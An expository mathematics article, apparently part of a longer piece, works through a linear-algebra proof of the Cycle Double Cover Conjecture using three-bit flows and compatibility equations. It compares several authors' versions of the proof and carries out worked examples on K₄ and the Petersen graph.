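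The condition allows only one pattern of pairs at a vertex. The three pairs contain six labels, counting repeats, and each label that appears must appear twice, so there are exactly three different labels, α, β and γ. Two edges cannot have the same pair, because the labels on the third edge would then appear only once each. So the pairs must be {α, β}, {β, γ} and {α, γ}. Kintali pictures them as the sides of a triangle with corners α, β and γ.

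### Three colours as a special case

A 3-edge-colouring gives suitable pairs. For any two different nonzero vectors p and q, we can assign {000, p} to the red edges, {000, q} to the blue edges and {p, q} to the green edges. Every vertex has one edge of each colour, so 000, p and q each appear there twice. Each label appears on all the edges of exactly two colours, so the lemma gives the cover that Szekeres found.

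Here the same three labels appear at every vertex, although the lemma doesn't require this. Neighbouring vertices must share the two labels on the edge between them, but their third labels can differ, so vertices farther apart may have no labels in common. This freedom makes the lemma useful for snarks.

### How the pairs relate to the flow

In the colouring example, the two labels on a red edge sum to p, those on a blue edge to q and those on a green edge to p + q. These sums form a nowhere-zero three-bit flow, as do the sums from any pair labels that satisfy the lemma. The sum on each edge is nonzero because the two labels are different. The sums on the three edges at a vertex add to zero because every label occurs an even number of times and cancels.

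We can therefore work backwards from a nowhere-zero three-bit flow f, looking for a pair of labels on each edge e that sum to f(e). Each edge has four possible pairs. For example, if f(e) = 001, the pairs are {000, 001}, {010, 011}, {100, 101} and {110, 111}.

### Choosing the pairs at one vertex

Let a, b and c be the edges at a vertex, with flow values x, y and z. These values are all different, and each is the sum of the other two. The table shows three ways to choose the pairs, where t can be any three-bit vector.

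| Edge | Flow value | Simplest choice | OpenAI's choice | Symmetric choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | {t, t + x} | {t, t + x} | {t + y, t + z} |
| b | y | {t, t + y} | {t + x, t + z} | {t + x, t + z} |
| c | z | {t, t + z} | {t, t + z} | {t + x, t + y} |

All of these pairs have the right sums, but the simplest choice fails the lemma's condition because t appears three times, while t + x, t + y and t + z appear once each. If we use the same t at every vertex, each edge e gets the pair {t, t + f(e)} from both of its ends, so the ends always agree, but the condition fails at every vertex.

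OpenAI's choice corrects this by changing the pair on b. It gives the edges a, b and c the *offsets* 000, x and 000. The first label on an edge is t plus the edge's offset, and the second is the first label plus the edge's flow value. The labels on b are therefore t + x and t + x + y, which equals t + z. For any t, the labels t, t + x and t + z now appear twice each, and no other label appears.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, described part of this differently in comments quoted by The Decoder. He imagined someone trying "the natural labelling", seeing it fail and giving up, while an AI model keeps trying small variations. If by "the natural labelling" he meant the simplest choice in the table, the variation that works changes the pair on only one edge out of three.

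The symmetric choice, which both Oum and Geelen use, gives each edge two labels, formed by adding t to the flow value of each of the other two edges. The labels t + x, t + y and t + z then appear twice each. Edge a gets t + y and t + z, which sum to y + z = x, as required, and the other two edges work in the same way.

Replacing t with t + y in the symmetric choice gives OpenAI's choice. The pair on a becomes {t + y + y, t + y + z} = {t, t + x}, the pair on b becomes {t + z, t + x}, and the pair on c becomes {t + z, t}. Since t can be any vector, both constructions produce the same eight sets of pairs. We will use the symmetric version from here on because, unlike OpenAI's, it doesn't require us to order the edges at each vertex and treat the middle one differently. We write t_v for the vector t at the vertex v and call it the *vertex shift*.

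These eight sets of pairs are the only ones that work at v. Adding x to the label that a and b share gives the other label on a, and adding y gives the other label on b. Those two labels must form the pair on c, and their sum is x + y = z, as required. The shared label can be any of the eight, so exactly eight of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of pairs satisfy the lemma at v. Choosing a vertex shift is therefore the same as choosing one of these valid combinations.

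Hušek and Šámal point out that t_v is also the sum of the three labels at v, because (t_v + x) + (t_v + y) + (t_v + z) = t_v. This lets us recover the shifts from a finished cover. Suppose that at most eight even subgraphs cover every edge of a cubic graph exactly twice, and that each subgraph is named by a different three-bit vector. Let f(e) be the sum of the two names on each edge e, and let t_v be the sum of the three names at each vertex v. The symmetric construction with this flow and these shifts gives back the same cover. The construction can therefore produce every double cover by at most eight even subgraphs.

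### When the two ends of an edge agree

We now have valid pairs at every vertex, but each edge gets two pairs, one from each end, and they may differ. In the flow on K₄ that we constructed from three spanning trees, ab has the vector 001. The other edges at a have the vectors 101 and 100, and those at b have 111 and 110. With t_a = t_b = 000, the edge ab gets the pair {101, 100} from a and {111, 110} from b. Setting t_b = 010 changes the second pair to {101, 100}, which matches the first, but it also changes the pairs that bc and bd get from b. We therefore have to choose the shifts at all vertices together.

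Let e be an edge with ends u and v. Let e′ be either of the other two edges at u, and e″ either of the other two at v. The third edge at u has the flow value f(e′) + f(e), so u gives e the pair

{t_u + f(e′), t_u + f(e′) + f(e)}.

In the same way, v gives e the pair

{t_v + f(e″), t_v + f(e″) + f(e)}.

The two labels in each pair differ by f(e), so the pairs are equal exactly when the first label from u is one of the two labels from v. This happens exactly when the sum of the two first labels, t_u + t_v + f(e′) + f(e″), is 000 or f(e).

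To express both possibilities in one equation, we introduce an unknown bit ε_e for each edge. The product ε_e f(e) is 000 if ε_e = 0 and f(e) if ε_e = 1. The ends of e agree exactly when some value of ε_e satisfies

t_u + t_v + ε_e f(e) = f(e′) + f(e″).

These are the *compatibility equations*, one for each edge. The bit ε_e records which way the pairs match. If it is 0, the first label from u equals the first label from v, and if it is 1, the first label from u equals the second label from v. (Hušek and Šámal also interpret this bit as a twist in a surface.)

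The choice of e′ and e″ doesn't affect whether the ends agree. Replacing e′ with the third edge at u adds f(e) to the right side, and flipping the bit ε_e cancels this term. The equations also hold for parallel edges, each of which has its own equation and bit.

Introducing the bits makes the problem linear. Without them, each edge would have two acceptable values of t_u + t_v, so a graph with m edges would have 2^m combinations to consider. The bits replace these combinations with one system of linear equations modulo 2, whose right sides depend only on the flow.

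### The equations for a 3-edge-colouring

If the flow comes from a 3-edge-colouring with the vectors p, q and p + q, using the same shift everywhere solves the equations. Every vertex has the same three flow values, so the two ends of an edge give it the same pair. The shift p + q gives the pairs {000, p}, {000, q} and {p, q} from above.

For a general flow, if the ends u and v of an edge e have equal shifts, they agree exactly when f(e′) + f(e″) is 000 or f(e). Then f(e″) is one of the flow values at u, so u and v have the same three flow values and therefore the same line in the Fano plane. We saw that the line cannot be the same at every vertex of a snark, so every connected snark needs at least two different shifts.

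A single flow can lead to different double covers, because even when equal shifts solve the equations, other shifts may solve them too. For example, K₄ has a flow with the vector p on ab and cd, q on ac and bd, and p + q on ad and bc. Equal shifts give the three cycles of length four. The shifts t_a = 000, t_b = p, t_c = q and t_d = p + q also solve the equations, and they give the four triangles.

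The cover by triangles illustrates a theorem that Tutte proved in 1948, as Zhang recounts. A cubic graph has a 3-edge-colouring exactly when it has a double cover by four even subgraphs whose edges can be directed to meet two conditions. Each subgraph must enter and leave every vertex equally often, and the two subgraphs that share an edge must run along it in opposite directions. The four triangles meet both conditions if we go around each face of a tetrahedron clockwise, as seen from outside.

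### Solving the equations on K₄

The flow from the spanning trees uses six different vectors, so equal shifts do not work for it. Its compatibility equations are still easy to write down, because on K₄ the right side of each is the vector on the opposite edge. For ab, we can choose e′ = ac and e″ = bc. These edges meet cd at c, so their vectors sum to the vector on cd.

| Edge | Its vector | Vector on the opposite edge | Allowed sums of the shifts at its ends |
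|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 001 | 010 | 010 or 011 |
| ac | 101 | 110 | 110 or 011 |
| ad | 100 | 111 | 111 or 011 |
| bc | 111 | 100 | 100 or 011 |
| bd | 110 | 101 | 101 or 011 |
| cd | 010 | 001 | 001 or 011 |

Let t_a = 000. By the first three rows, t_b is 010 or 011, t_c is 110 or 011, and t_d is 111 or 011. Of the four combinations of t_b and t_c, only t_b = 010 with t_c = 110 gives an allowed sum for bc, which is 100. The value t_d = 011 would give t_b + t_d = 010 + 011 = 001, which is not allowed for bd, so t_d = 111. Finally, t_c + t_d = 110 + 111 = 001, which is allowed for cd.

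The ends of every edge now agree. The resulting pairs are as follows.

| Edge | Pair label |
|---|---|
| ab | {100, 101} |
| ac | {001, 100} |
| ad | {001, 101} |
| bc | {011, 100} |
| bd | {011, 101} |
| cd | {001, 011} |

Label 001 appears on ac, ad and cd, which form the triangle acd. Labels 011, 100 and 101 give the triangles bcd, abc and abd in the same way. The other four labels do not appear. So this flow produces the cover by four triangles, although the even subgraphs given by its three bits do not form a double cover.

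### As many equations as unknowns

A cubic graph with n vertices has 3n/2 edges. Each vertex shift has three unknown bits, and each edge adds the unknown bit ε_e, so there are 3n + 3n/2 = 9n/2 unknowns. Each edge also gives one compatibility equation between three-bit vectors, which amounts to three equations between bits. That makes 3 × 3n/2 = 9n/2 equations, as many as there are unknowns. K₄ has 18 of each, and the Petersen graph has 45.

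The equation for ab on K₄ shows what the edge bits do. If we write t_a = a₁a₂a₃ and t_b = b₁b₂b₃, then t_a + t_b + ε_ab · 001 = 010 consists of the three equations

- a₁ + b₁ = 0,
- a₂ + b₂ = 1,
- a₃ + b₃ + ε_ab = 0.

We can always choose ε_ab to satisfy the third equation, so only the first two restrict the shifts. Every other edge likewise puts two conditions on the shifts. Oum removes the edge bits this way and gets a smaller system of 3n equations in 3n unknowns.

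A rough count of the possible pairs gives the same balance. Each of the 3n/2 edges has four candidate pairs, so there are 4^(3n/2) = 8ⁿ ways to choose one pair for every edge. At each vertex, one in eight combinations satisfies the lemma. If the conditions at different vertices were independent, one of the 8ⁿ choices would satisfy all of them on average. This does not guarantee a solution for every graph.

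Solutions come in groups of eight, and all eight in a group describe the same double cover. If we add the same vector Δ to every vertex shift, each sum t_u + t_v stays the same because Δ + Δ = 000, so all the equations still hold. This renames each label s as s + Δ but leaves the cycles unchanged, and there are eight choices of Δ. On K₄ with the flow from the spanning trees, we found only one solution with t_a = 000, so there are eight in total.

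On a connected graph, two solutions for the same flow give the same cycles only if they are related in this way, as Hušek and Šámal also prove. Suppose two solutions give the same cycles but name them differently. The two names on an edge must sum to f(e) in both solutions, so if one name changes by Δ, the other does too. The change is therefore the same for all cycles at a vertex and, because the graph is connected, for all cycles in the graph.

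Solutions come in groups of eight, so the system is *singular*, meaning that it does not have exactly one solution for every possible right side. There are 2^(9n/2) ways to choose the unknown bits and equally many possible right sides. Each choice satisfies the equations for exactly one right side, and every right side that has a solution has at least eight, so at most one in eight right sides has a solution.

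In the K₄ example, changing one right side can leave the system with no solution. If the right side of the equation for ab were 000 instead of 010, t_a + t_b would have to be 000 or 001. With t_a = 000 again, the equations for ac, ad, bc and bd would force t_b = 000 and t_c = t_d = 011. But then t_c + t_d would be 000, which is not allowed for cd. So counting equations and unknowns is not enough to prove that the system has a solution. The proof has to use the fact that the right sides come from a flow.

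## Why the equations always have a solution

A system of linear equations modulo 2 has no solution only when some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. The last step of the proof describes every sum that could produce this contradiction, then shows by counting edges that none of them does.

### When a system modulo 2 has no solution

Let p and q be unknown bits, and consider the equations

p + q = 0,

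p + q = 1.

If we add them, each unknown appears twice on the left and cancels, which leaves 0 = 1. So no values of p and q can satisfy both equations. Likewise, a larger system has no solution if some of its equations add up to 0 = 1.

The converse is also true. If a system modulo 2 has no solution, some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. Kintali proves this with Gaussian elimination, the standard method of solving linear equations. We pick an equation that contains some unknown, add it to every other equation that contains the same unknown, which removes the unknown from them, and set the first equation aside. We repeat this until the remaining equations contain no unknowns, so each is 0 = 0 or 0 = 1. If none is 0 = 1, we can go back through the equations we set aside, starting with the last, and choose a value for the eliminated unknown in each so that the equation holds. A system without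 a solution must therefore produce 0 = 1. Since the method only adds equations together, this 0 = 1 is a sum of some of the original equations.

K₄ is a larger example. The system for the flow from the spanning trees had a solution, but it had none after we changed the right side for ab from 010 to 000. To see why, we write t_a = a₁a₂a₃, and similarly for the other vertices, and take these six of the 18 equations between bits in the original system.

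| Edge | Bit | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| ab | second | a₂ + b₂ = 1 |
| ac | second | a₂ + c₂ = 1 |
| bc | second | b₂ + c₂ + ε_bc = 0 |
| bc | third | b₃ + c₃ + ε_bc = 0 |
| bd | third | b₃ + d₃ = 1 |
| cd | third | c₃ + d₃ = 1 |

Every unknown appears twice, so the left sides add up to 0. Four of the right sides are 1, so the right sides also add up to 0. Changing the right side for ab to 000 turns the first equation into a₂ + b₂ = 0. Adding the equations then gives 0 = 1, so they have no solution.

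The right sides come from the flow, and we need to show that whenever the left sides cancel, an even number of the right sides are 1.

### Annihilator flows

Let r(e) = f(e′) + f(e″) be the right side of the compatibility equation for an edge e with ends u and v. The equation is then

t_u + t_v + ε_e f(e) = r(e).

The equation for an edge e consists of three equations between bits, and a sum may include any of them. We record which ones we include in a three-bit vector h(e), whose first bit is 1 if we include the first equation, and so on. In the example, h is 010 on ab and ac, 011 on bc, 001 on bd and cd, and 000 on ad.

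The *dot product* h·s of two three-bit vectors is the number of positions in which both have a 1, taken modulo 2. For example, 101·110 = 1 and 101·111 = 0. The dot product distributes over addition, so h·(s + s′) = h·s + h·s′ and (h + h′)·s = h·s + h′·s. Two vectors are *orthogonal* if their dot product is 0.

Adding up the selected equations for e gives

h(e)·t_u + h(e)·t_v + ε_e (h(e)·f(e)) = h(e)·r(e).

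We now add these up over all edges. The left side vanishes exactly when every unknown cancels, which requires two conditions.

- The bit ε_e appears only in the equation for e, where it is multiplied by h(e)·f(e). It therefore cancels exactly when h(e)·f(e) = 0.
- The shift t_v appears in the equations for the three edges at v. If H is the sum of h over these edges, the terms with t_v add up to H·t_v. They cancel for every value of t_v exactly when H = 000. (If the first bit of H were 1, for example, setting t_v = 100 would give 1.)

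The first condition means that h is orthogonal to f on every edge. The second means that h is a flow, although it may be 000 on some edges. Hušek and Šámal call such an h an *annihilator flow* of f. Annihilator flows correspond exactly to the sums of equations in which the left sides add up to zero.

One annihilator flow is 000 everywhere, which corresponds to adding no equations. We can always make others from f. One way is to set the first bit of every vector to 0 and swap the other two bits, so that f₁f₂f₃ becomes 0f₃f₂. The dot product of the new vector with the old one is f₃f₂ + f₂f₃ = 0. The new vectors still sum to 000 at each vertex, because the vectors of f do and each new bit is either 0 or copied from a fixed position in f. In the K₄ example, this changes the vector on ab from 001 to 010 and the vector on bc from 111 to 011. We can also set the second or third bit to 0 and swap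 the remaining two. The three resulting flows and their sums give eight annihilator flows, including the one that is 000 everywhere.

For each annihilator flow h, the equations have a solution only if the numbers h(e)·r(e) add up to 0. The eight flows above give three independent conditions of this kind, and half of all possible right sides satisfy each one. This also shows that at most one in eight right sides has a solution.

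Hušek and Šámal also relate annihilator flows to the number of solutions. If there are 2^d annihilator flows, d of the 9n/2 equations follow from the others. The system has as many unknowns as equations, so d unknowns remain free, and there are 2^d solutions if there are any. With the spanning-tree flow, K₄ has eight annihilator flows and eight solutions. With the flow from the 3-edge-colouring, it has 16 of each. Eight of these solutions describe the cover by three cycles of length four, and the other eight describe the cover by four triangles.

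### The parity at one vertex

We take any annihilator flow h and add up the right sides h(e)·r(e). Since r(e) is the sum of one flow value from each end of e, we can group the terms by vertex. A vertex v contributes h(e)·f(e′) for each of its three edges e, where e′ is one of the other two edges at v. Both choices of e′ give the same result, because the two possible values of f(e′) differ by f(e), and h(e)·f(e) = 0.

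Let a, b and c be the edges at v, with flow values x, y and z. There are nine dot products between the three values of h and the three values of f.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(a) | 0 | λ_v | λ_v |
| h(b) | λ_v | 0 | λ_v |
| h(c) | λ_v | λ_v | 0 |

The diagonal entries are 0 because h is orthogonal to f on every edge. Each row sums to 0 because x + y + z = 000, and each column sums to 0 because h(a) + h(b) + h(c) = 000. The two off-diagonal entries in each row are therefore equal, as are the two in each column. We can get from any off-diagonal entry to any other by moving alternately along rows and columns, so all six have the same value. We call this value λ_v, the *vertex parity*.

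The contribution of v to the right side is the sum of one off-diagonal entry from each row, which is λ_v + λ_v + λ_v = λ_v.

The vertex parity is 1 if an odd number of the vectors h(a), h(b) and h(c) are nonzero, and 0 if an even number are. To prove this, we consider the two possible values of λ_v separately.

Suppose λ_v = 1. Every row of the table contains a 1, but the dot product of 000 with any vector is 0, so none of the three vectors can be 000. The number of nonzero vectors is therefore three, which is odd.

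Now suppose λ_v = 0. Then h(a), h(b) and h(c) are all orthogonal to x, y and z. Because x and y are nonzero and different, four of the eight three-bit vectors are orthogonal to x, and two of those four are also orthogonal to y. These two are orthogonal to z as well, since z = x + y. One of them is 000. Let n be the other. Each of h(a), h(b) and h(c) is either 000 or n, and they sum to 000, so n appears either twice or not at all. The number of nonzero vectors is therefore even.

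Only this case of the argument requires the vectors to have at most three bits. With four or more bits, several nonzero vectors are orthogonal to both x and y, and three of them can sum to zero.

Both cases occur in the K₄ example. At a, the edges ab, ac and ad have flow values 001, 101 and 100 and h values 010, 010 and 000. Each h value is orthogonal to all three flow values, so λ_a = 0. Two of the h values are nonzero. At b, the edges ab, bc and bd have flow values 001, 111 and 110 and h values 010, 011 and 001. The dot product of each h value with the flow value of either other edge is 1, so λ_b = 1. All three h values are nonzero.

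### Counting over the whole graph

The right sides add up to the sum of λ_v over all vertices. Modulo 2, each λ_v equals the number of edges at v on which h is nonzero. Every such edge has two ends, so it contributes 2 to the sum. The right sides therefore add up to 0 modulo 2.

Therefore, whenever the left sides of some of the compatibility equations add up to 0, the right sides do too. No sum of these equations can give 0 = 1, so they have a solution.

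In the K₄ example, h is nonzero on two edges at a, three at b, three at c and two at d. The total is 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10, twice the number of edges on which h is nonzero.

Hušek and Šámal describe the same count using the *handshaking lemma*, which states that every graph has an even number of vertices of odd degree. Deleting all edges on which h is 000 leaves no vertex of degree 1, because a single nonzero vector doesn't sum to 000. Every vertex therefore has degree 0, 2 or 3, and λ_v = 1 exactly at the vertices of degree 3. By the lemma, there is an even number of these.

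This completes the proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, since the earlier steps turn any solution of the equations into a cycle double cover.

Kintali points out that this step assumes little about the graph. The graph has to be cubic, because the table needs three edges at each vertex, and it can't have loops, because the count relies on every edge having two different ends. It need not be connected, and once we have a flow, we don't use the absence of bridges again. The step works for every nowhere-zero three-bit flow, so we don't have to look for a suitable one.

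### OpenAI's version with dual vectors

The proof treats the left sides of the compatibility equations as a linear map L. The input to L is a choice of all the shifts and edge bits, and the output is a list of three-bit vectors, one for each edge. The equations have a solution exactly when the list of right sides is a possible output of L.

To test this, the proof assigns each edge a *dual vector* η_e, a linear function that turns a three-bit vector into a single bit. Any such function is the dot product with a fixed vector, whose three bits are the function's values at 100, 010 and 001. So η_e(s) is h(e)·s in different notation, and the conditions on η are those for an annihilator flow. This version uses the general theorem that a list is a possible output of L exactly when every family of dual vectors that gives 0 on all outputs also gives 0 on that list. For systems modulo 2, this is equivalent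 to the criterion about 0 = 1.

OpenAI's choice of pairs also shortens the calculation at a vertex. Only the edge b has a nonzero offset, x, so only b contributes to the right side, and its contribution is h(b)·x, a single entry of the table. The symmetric choice gives three terms to add, but it makes it easier to see that λ_v does not depend on the order of the edges.

Kintali uses the same offsets but treats the case λ_v = 0 differently. Let w be a vector outside the plane {000, x, y, z}. A three-bit vector is determined by its dot products with x, y and w. When λ_v = 0, the dot products with x and y are 0 for all three values of h, so each value is nonzero exactly when its dot product with w is 1. If h(a)·w = A and h(b)·w = B, then h(c)·w = A + B. Either none or two of A, B and A + B are 1, so the number of nonzero values is even, and we don't have to find n.

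### Oum's version with orthogonal complements

Oum avoids dual spaces by using a fact about matrices. Let b be the vector of right sides in a system of m equations, with one bit per equation, and let y be a vector of m bits that selects which equations to add. The system has a solution exactly when b is orthogonal to every y for which the left sides of the selected equations add up to zero. In matrix terms, the *column space* is the *orthogonal complement* of the *left nullspace*.

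One direction is immediate, because a solution makes every sum of equations true. The converse follows by counting. If 2^r right sides have a solution, then the left sides cancel for 2^(m−r) vectors y, and exactly 2^r vectors b are orthogonal to every such y. These include the 2^r right sides that have a solution, so the two sets are the same.

In the two-equation example, the left sides are always equal, so the right sides 00 and 11 have solutions and 01 and 10 do not. The left sides cancel for y = 00 and y = 11, and the vectors orthogonal to both are again 00 and 11. The counting argument still works even though this space is its own orthogonal complement, which cannot happen with real vectors because only the zero vector is orthogonal to itself.

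Oum's smaller system omits the edge bits and keeps two equations for each edge e. These equations come from taking dot products with two vectors orthogonal to f(e). Any combination of these vectors is also orthogonal to f(e), so h(e)·f(e) = 0 holds automatically, and only the condition at the vertices remains to be derived.

Oum states the resulting criterion for vectors of length two or more, and for other number systems as well as arithmetic modulo 2. This separates the general linear algebra from the part specific to the problem. OpenAI's proof mixes the two, so it is harder to see that the number of bits matters only at the end, in the count at a vertex.

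### Geelen's version with edges leaving a set

Geelen argues by contradiction. Suppose the compatibility equations have no solution. Then some annihilator flow h gives 0 = 1. By the table, the equation for an edge with ends u and v contributes λ_u + λ_v to the right side. This sum is 1 only if the two vertex parities differ.

Let X be the set of vertices with vertex parity 0. The equations that contribute 1 are exactly those for the edges that leave X, meaning edges with one end in X and one outside. Since the right sides add up to 1, an odd number of edges leave X.

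If an edge leaves X, its end outside X has vertex parity 1, so h is nonzero on the edge. At every vertex in X, h is nonzero on an even number of edges. Adding these numbers over X gives an even total, which counts each edge leaving X once and each edge inside X twice or not at all. So an even number of edges leave X, which contradicts the assumption.

In the K₄ example, X consists of a and d. The edges that leave X are ab, ac, bd and cd, which are the four edges whose equations in the first table have right side 1. Both ends of bc lie outside X, and both of its equations have right side 0.

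OpenAI's count shows that the total is even, but not which equations contribute to it. Geelen's version identifies these equations and shows why there is an even number of them. It also assumes slightly less at vertices with parity 1, where it uses only that h is nonzero on each edge, not that the number of edges is odd. However, OpenAI's version doesn't need the set X and handles all vertices in the same way.

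### Finding a cover efficiently

These arguments prove that a solution exists but don't give the shifts. We can find one by Gaussian elimination, which takes at most about N³ single-bit operations for N equations in N unknowns. Here N = 9n/2, so the time grows no faster than the cube of the number of vertices. A cubic graph with 1,000 vertices leads to 4,500 equations, which an ordinary computer can solve quickly, whereas trying every combination of shifts would mean checking 8^1000 of them.

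This assumes that we already have a flow. *Minimum Cost Nowhere-zero Flows and Cut-balanced Orientations* (2025) describes Seymour's proof of the 6-flow theorem as non-constructive. However, Younger's *Integer flows* (1983) gives an algorithm that finds a nowhere-zero 6-flow in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size.

We can turn such a 6-flow into a three-bit flow by repeated halving. The edges with odd values form an even subgraph, because the values at each vertex have an even total. We set the first bit to 1 on these edges and to 0 on all others. We then split this subgraph into cycles, send one unit around each of them, and add the result to the flow. All the values are now even, so we can halve them to get another integer flow. Its odd values determine the second bit in the same way, and one more round determines the third.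 An edge whose original value was odd has 1 as its first bit. If the value was 2 or −2, the second bit is 1, and if it was 4 or −4, the third bit is 1, so no edge gets 000.

Building the rings, shrinking them again and splitting closed trails into cycles also take polynomial time, so the proof gives an efficient way to find a cycle double cover of any bridgeless graph.

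## The proof carried out on the Petersen graph

The Petersen graph is the smallest snark. None of the three earlier results that OpenAI cites covers it, because it is not planar, has no 3-edge-colouring, and contains a Petersen subdivision, namely itself. It is already cubic and bridgeless, so we can skip the reduction and start with the flow.

We call the corners of the outer pentagon u₀ to u₄ and the points of the inner star v₀ to v₄. The edges are uᵢuᵢ₊₁, uᵢvᵢ and vᵢvᵢ₊₂ for i = 0 to 4, where we subtract 5 from any index above 4. For example, v₃ is joined to v₀ and v₁.

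The Petersen graph has no 3-edge-colouring. Suppose it had one. No colour can appear on three edges of the outer pentagon, since two of them would meet, so two colours appear twice and the third once. By rotating the graph and naming the colours suitably, we can assume that u₄u₀ is the only green edge of the pentagon and that u₀u₁, u₁u₂, u₂u₃ and u₃u₄ are red, blue, red and blue. Then u₀v₀ must be blue, u₁v₁, u₂v₂ and u₃v₃ must be green, and u₄v₄ must be red. The edge v₀v₂ meets a blue edge at v₀ and a green one at v₂, so it is red. The third edge at v₀, which is v₀v₃, must then be green, but it meets the green edge u₃v₃ at v₃.

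### A flow with seven values

We write each three-bit vector as a number from 0 to 7, so 110 is 6. Addition is still bit by bit, so 3 + 5 = 6. The following values form a nowhere-zero three-bit flow.

| Edges | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uᵢuᵢ₊₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| uᵢvᵢ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| vᵢvᵢ₊₂ | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

At u₀, the edges to u₁, u₄ and v₀ have the values 1, 5 and 4, which sum to 0. The values also sum to 0 at u₃ (3, 4 and 7), v₀ (4, 6 and 2), v₃ (7, 5 and 2) and the other six vertices.

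The three bits give three even subgraphs, each of which happens to be a single cycle. The edges whose first bit is 1 form a cycle of length 8, those whose second bit is 1 form another of length 8, and those whose third bit is 1 form one of length 9. A double cover of the 15 edges needs 30 edge occurrences, but these cycles have only 25. They cover u₃v₃ and v₂v₄ three times each and several other edges only once.

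The flow uses all seven nonzero vectors, and all seven lines of the Fano plane occur at its vertices. For example, the line at u₁ is {1, 2, 3} and the line at v₁ is {3, 5, 6}. A 3-edge-colouring, by contrast, would have the same line at every vertex.

### Solving the 45 equations

One solution of the 45 equations in 45 unknown bits has the following vertex shifts.

| Vertices | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 |
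|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uᵢ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| vᵢ | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

These shifts are for the symmetric choice of pairs. With OpenAI's choice, the same cover has different shifts. For example, if u₄u₀ is the middle edge, the shift at u₀ is 1 instead of 4.

We first check the edge u₀u₁, which has flow value 1. Let e′ be u₄u₀, with value 5, and let e″ be u₁u₂, with value 2. The compatibility equation is

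4 + 3 + ε · 1 = 5 + 2.

Both 4 + 3 and 5 + 2 equal 7, so ε = 0. The pair from u₀ is {4 + 5, 4 + 4} = {1, 0}, and the pair from u₁ is {3 + 2, 3 + 3} = {1, 0}. The pairs agree in the order written.

The edge u₀v₀ has flow value 4. Let e′ be u₀u₁, with value 1, and let e″ be v₀v₂, with value 6. The equation is

4 + 7 + ε · 4 = 1 + 6.

Now 4 + 7 is 3 and 1 + 6 is 7. They differ by 4, the flow value of the edge, so ε = 1. The pair from u₀ is {4 + 1, 4 + 5} = {5, 1}, and the pair from v₀ is {7 + 6, 7 + 2} = {1, 5}. The pairs are the same, but their labels are in the opposite order.

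The next table gives the result for every edge. The third column lists the two sums of shifts that the equation allows, and the fourth gives the actual sum.

| Edge | Flow value | Allowed sums | Actual sum | Pair label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀u₁ | 1 | 6 or 7 | 7 | {0, 1} |
| u₁u₂ | 2 | 0 or 2 | 2 | {0, 2} |
| u₂u₃ | 3 | 5 or 6 | 6 | {0, 3} |
| u₃u₄ | 4 | 2 or 6 | 6 | {0, 4} |
| u₄u₀ | 5 | 0 or 5 | 5 | {0, 5} |
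| u₀v₀ | 4 | 3 or 7 | 3 | {1, 5} |
| u₁v₁ | 3 | 4 or 7 | 4 | {1, 2} |
| u₂v₂ | 1 | 4 or 5 | 5 | {2, 3} |
| u₃v₃ | 7 | 1 or 6 | 1 | {3, 4} |
| u₄v₄ | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 | {4, 5} |
| v₀v₂ | 6 | 3 or 5 | 3 | {3, 5} |
| v₁v₃ | 5 | 1 or 4 | 1 | {1, 4} |
| v₂v₄ | 7 | 0 or 7 | 7 | {2, 5} |
| v₃v₀ | 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 | {1, 3} |
| v₄v₁ | 6 | 2 or 4 | 4 | {2, 4} |

### Six pentagons

Label 0 appears on the five edges of the outer pentagon. Each of the labels 1 to 5 also gives a pentagon.

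| Label | Cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | u₀u₁u₂u₃u₄ |
| 1 | u₀u₁v₁v₃v₀ |
| 2 | u₁u₂v₂v₄v₁ |
| 3 | u₂u₃v₃v₀v₂ |
| 4 | u₃u₄v₄v₁v₃ |
| 5 | u₄u₀v₀v₂v₄ |

The last five follow the pattern uᵢuᵢ₊₁vᵢ₊₁vᵢ₊₃vᵢ for i = 0 to 4. Labels 6 and 7 do not appear. The six pentagons have 6 × 5 = 30 edges in total, and every edge of the graph lies in exactly two of them.

Each of the 15 pairs of labels from 0 to 5 appears on exactly one edge. Any two of the pentagons therefore share exactly one edge, so no two of them could have the same label.

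Hušek and Šámal note that gluing a disc along every cycle of a double cover of a cubic graph produces a surface on which the cycles are the boundaries of the faces. For this cover, the surface is the projective plane, which we get from a sphere by treating opposite points as the same point. If we do this to a dodecahedron, its 20 corners and 30 edges become the 10 vertices and 15 edges of the Petersen graph, and its 12 faces become the 6 pentagons of the cover.

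The answer is this tidy because we chose a flow that comes from labeling the six pentagons with different three-bit vectors and adding the two labels on each edge. The proof doesn't require such a flow, since its equations have a solution for every nowhere-zero three-bit flow. The Petersen graph has 28,560 of them. (Over a group with k elements, the number of nowhere-zero flows is (k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4)(k² − 5k + 10), which is 0 for k = 4 because the graph is a snark.) We can give the six pentagons different labels in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 ways. Adding the same vector to all six labels doesn't change the flow, so 20,160 / 8 = 2,520 of the flows can produce this cover. The others lead to different covers.

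### A second cover from the same flow

If we keep the shift 4 at u₀ and work through the allowed sums, we find exactly one other solution.

| Vertices | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uᵢ | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| vᵢ | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

For example, the shifts at u₂ and u₃ now sum to 3 + 6 = 5, which is the other allowed value for u₂u₃. This solution uses only five labels.

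| Label | Cycle | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | u₀u₁u₂v₂v₄u₄ | 6 |
| 1 | u₀u₁v₁v₄u₄u₃u₂v₂v₀ | 9 |
| 2 | u₁u₂u₃v₃v₁ | 5 |
| 5 | u₀u₄u₃v₃v₀ | 5 |
| 7 | v₀v₂v₄v₁v₃ | 5 |

The lengths again add up to 30. A double cover of a snark needs at least five even subgraphs, and it is still unknown whether five are enough for every bridgeless graph.

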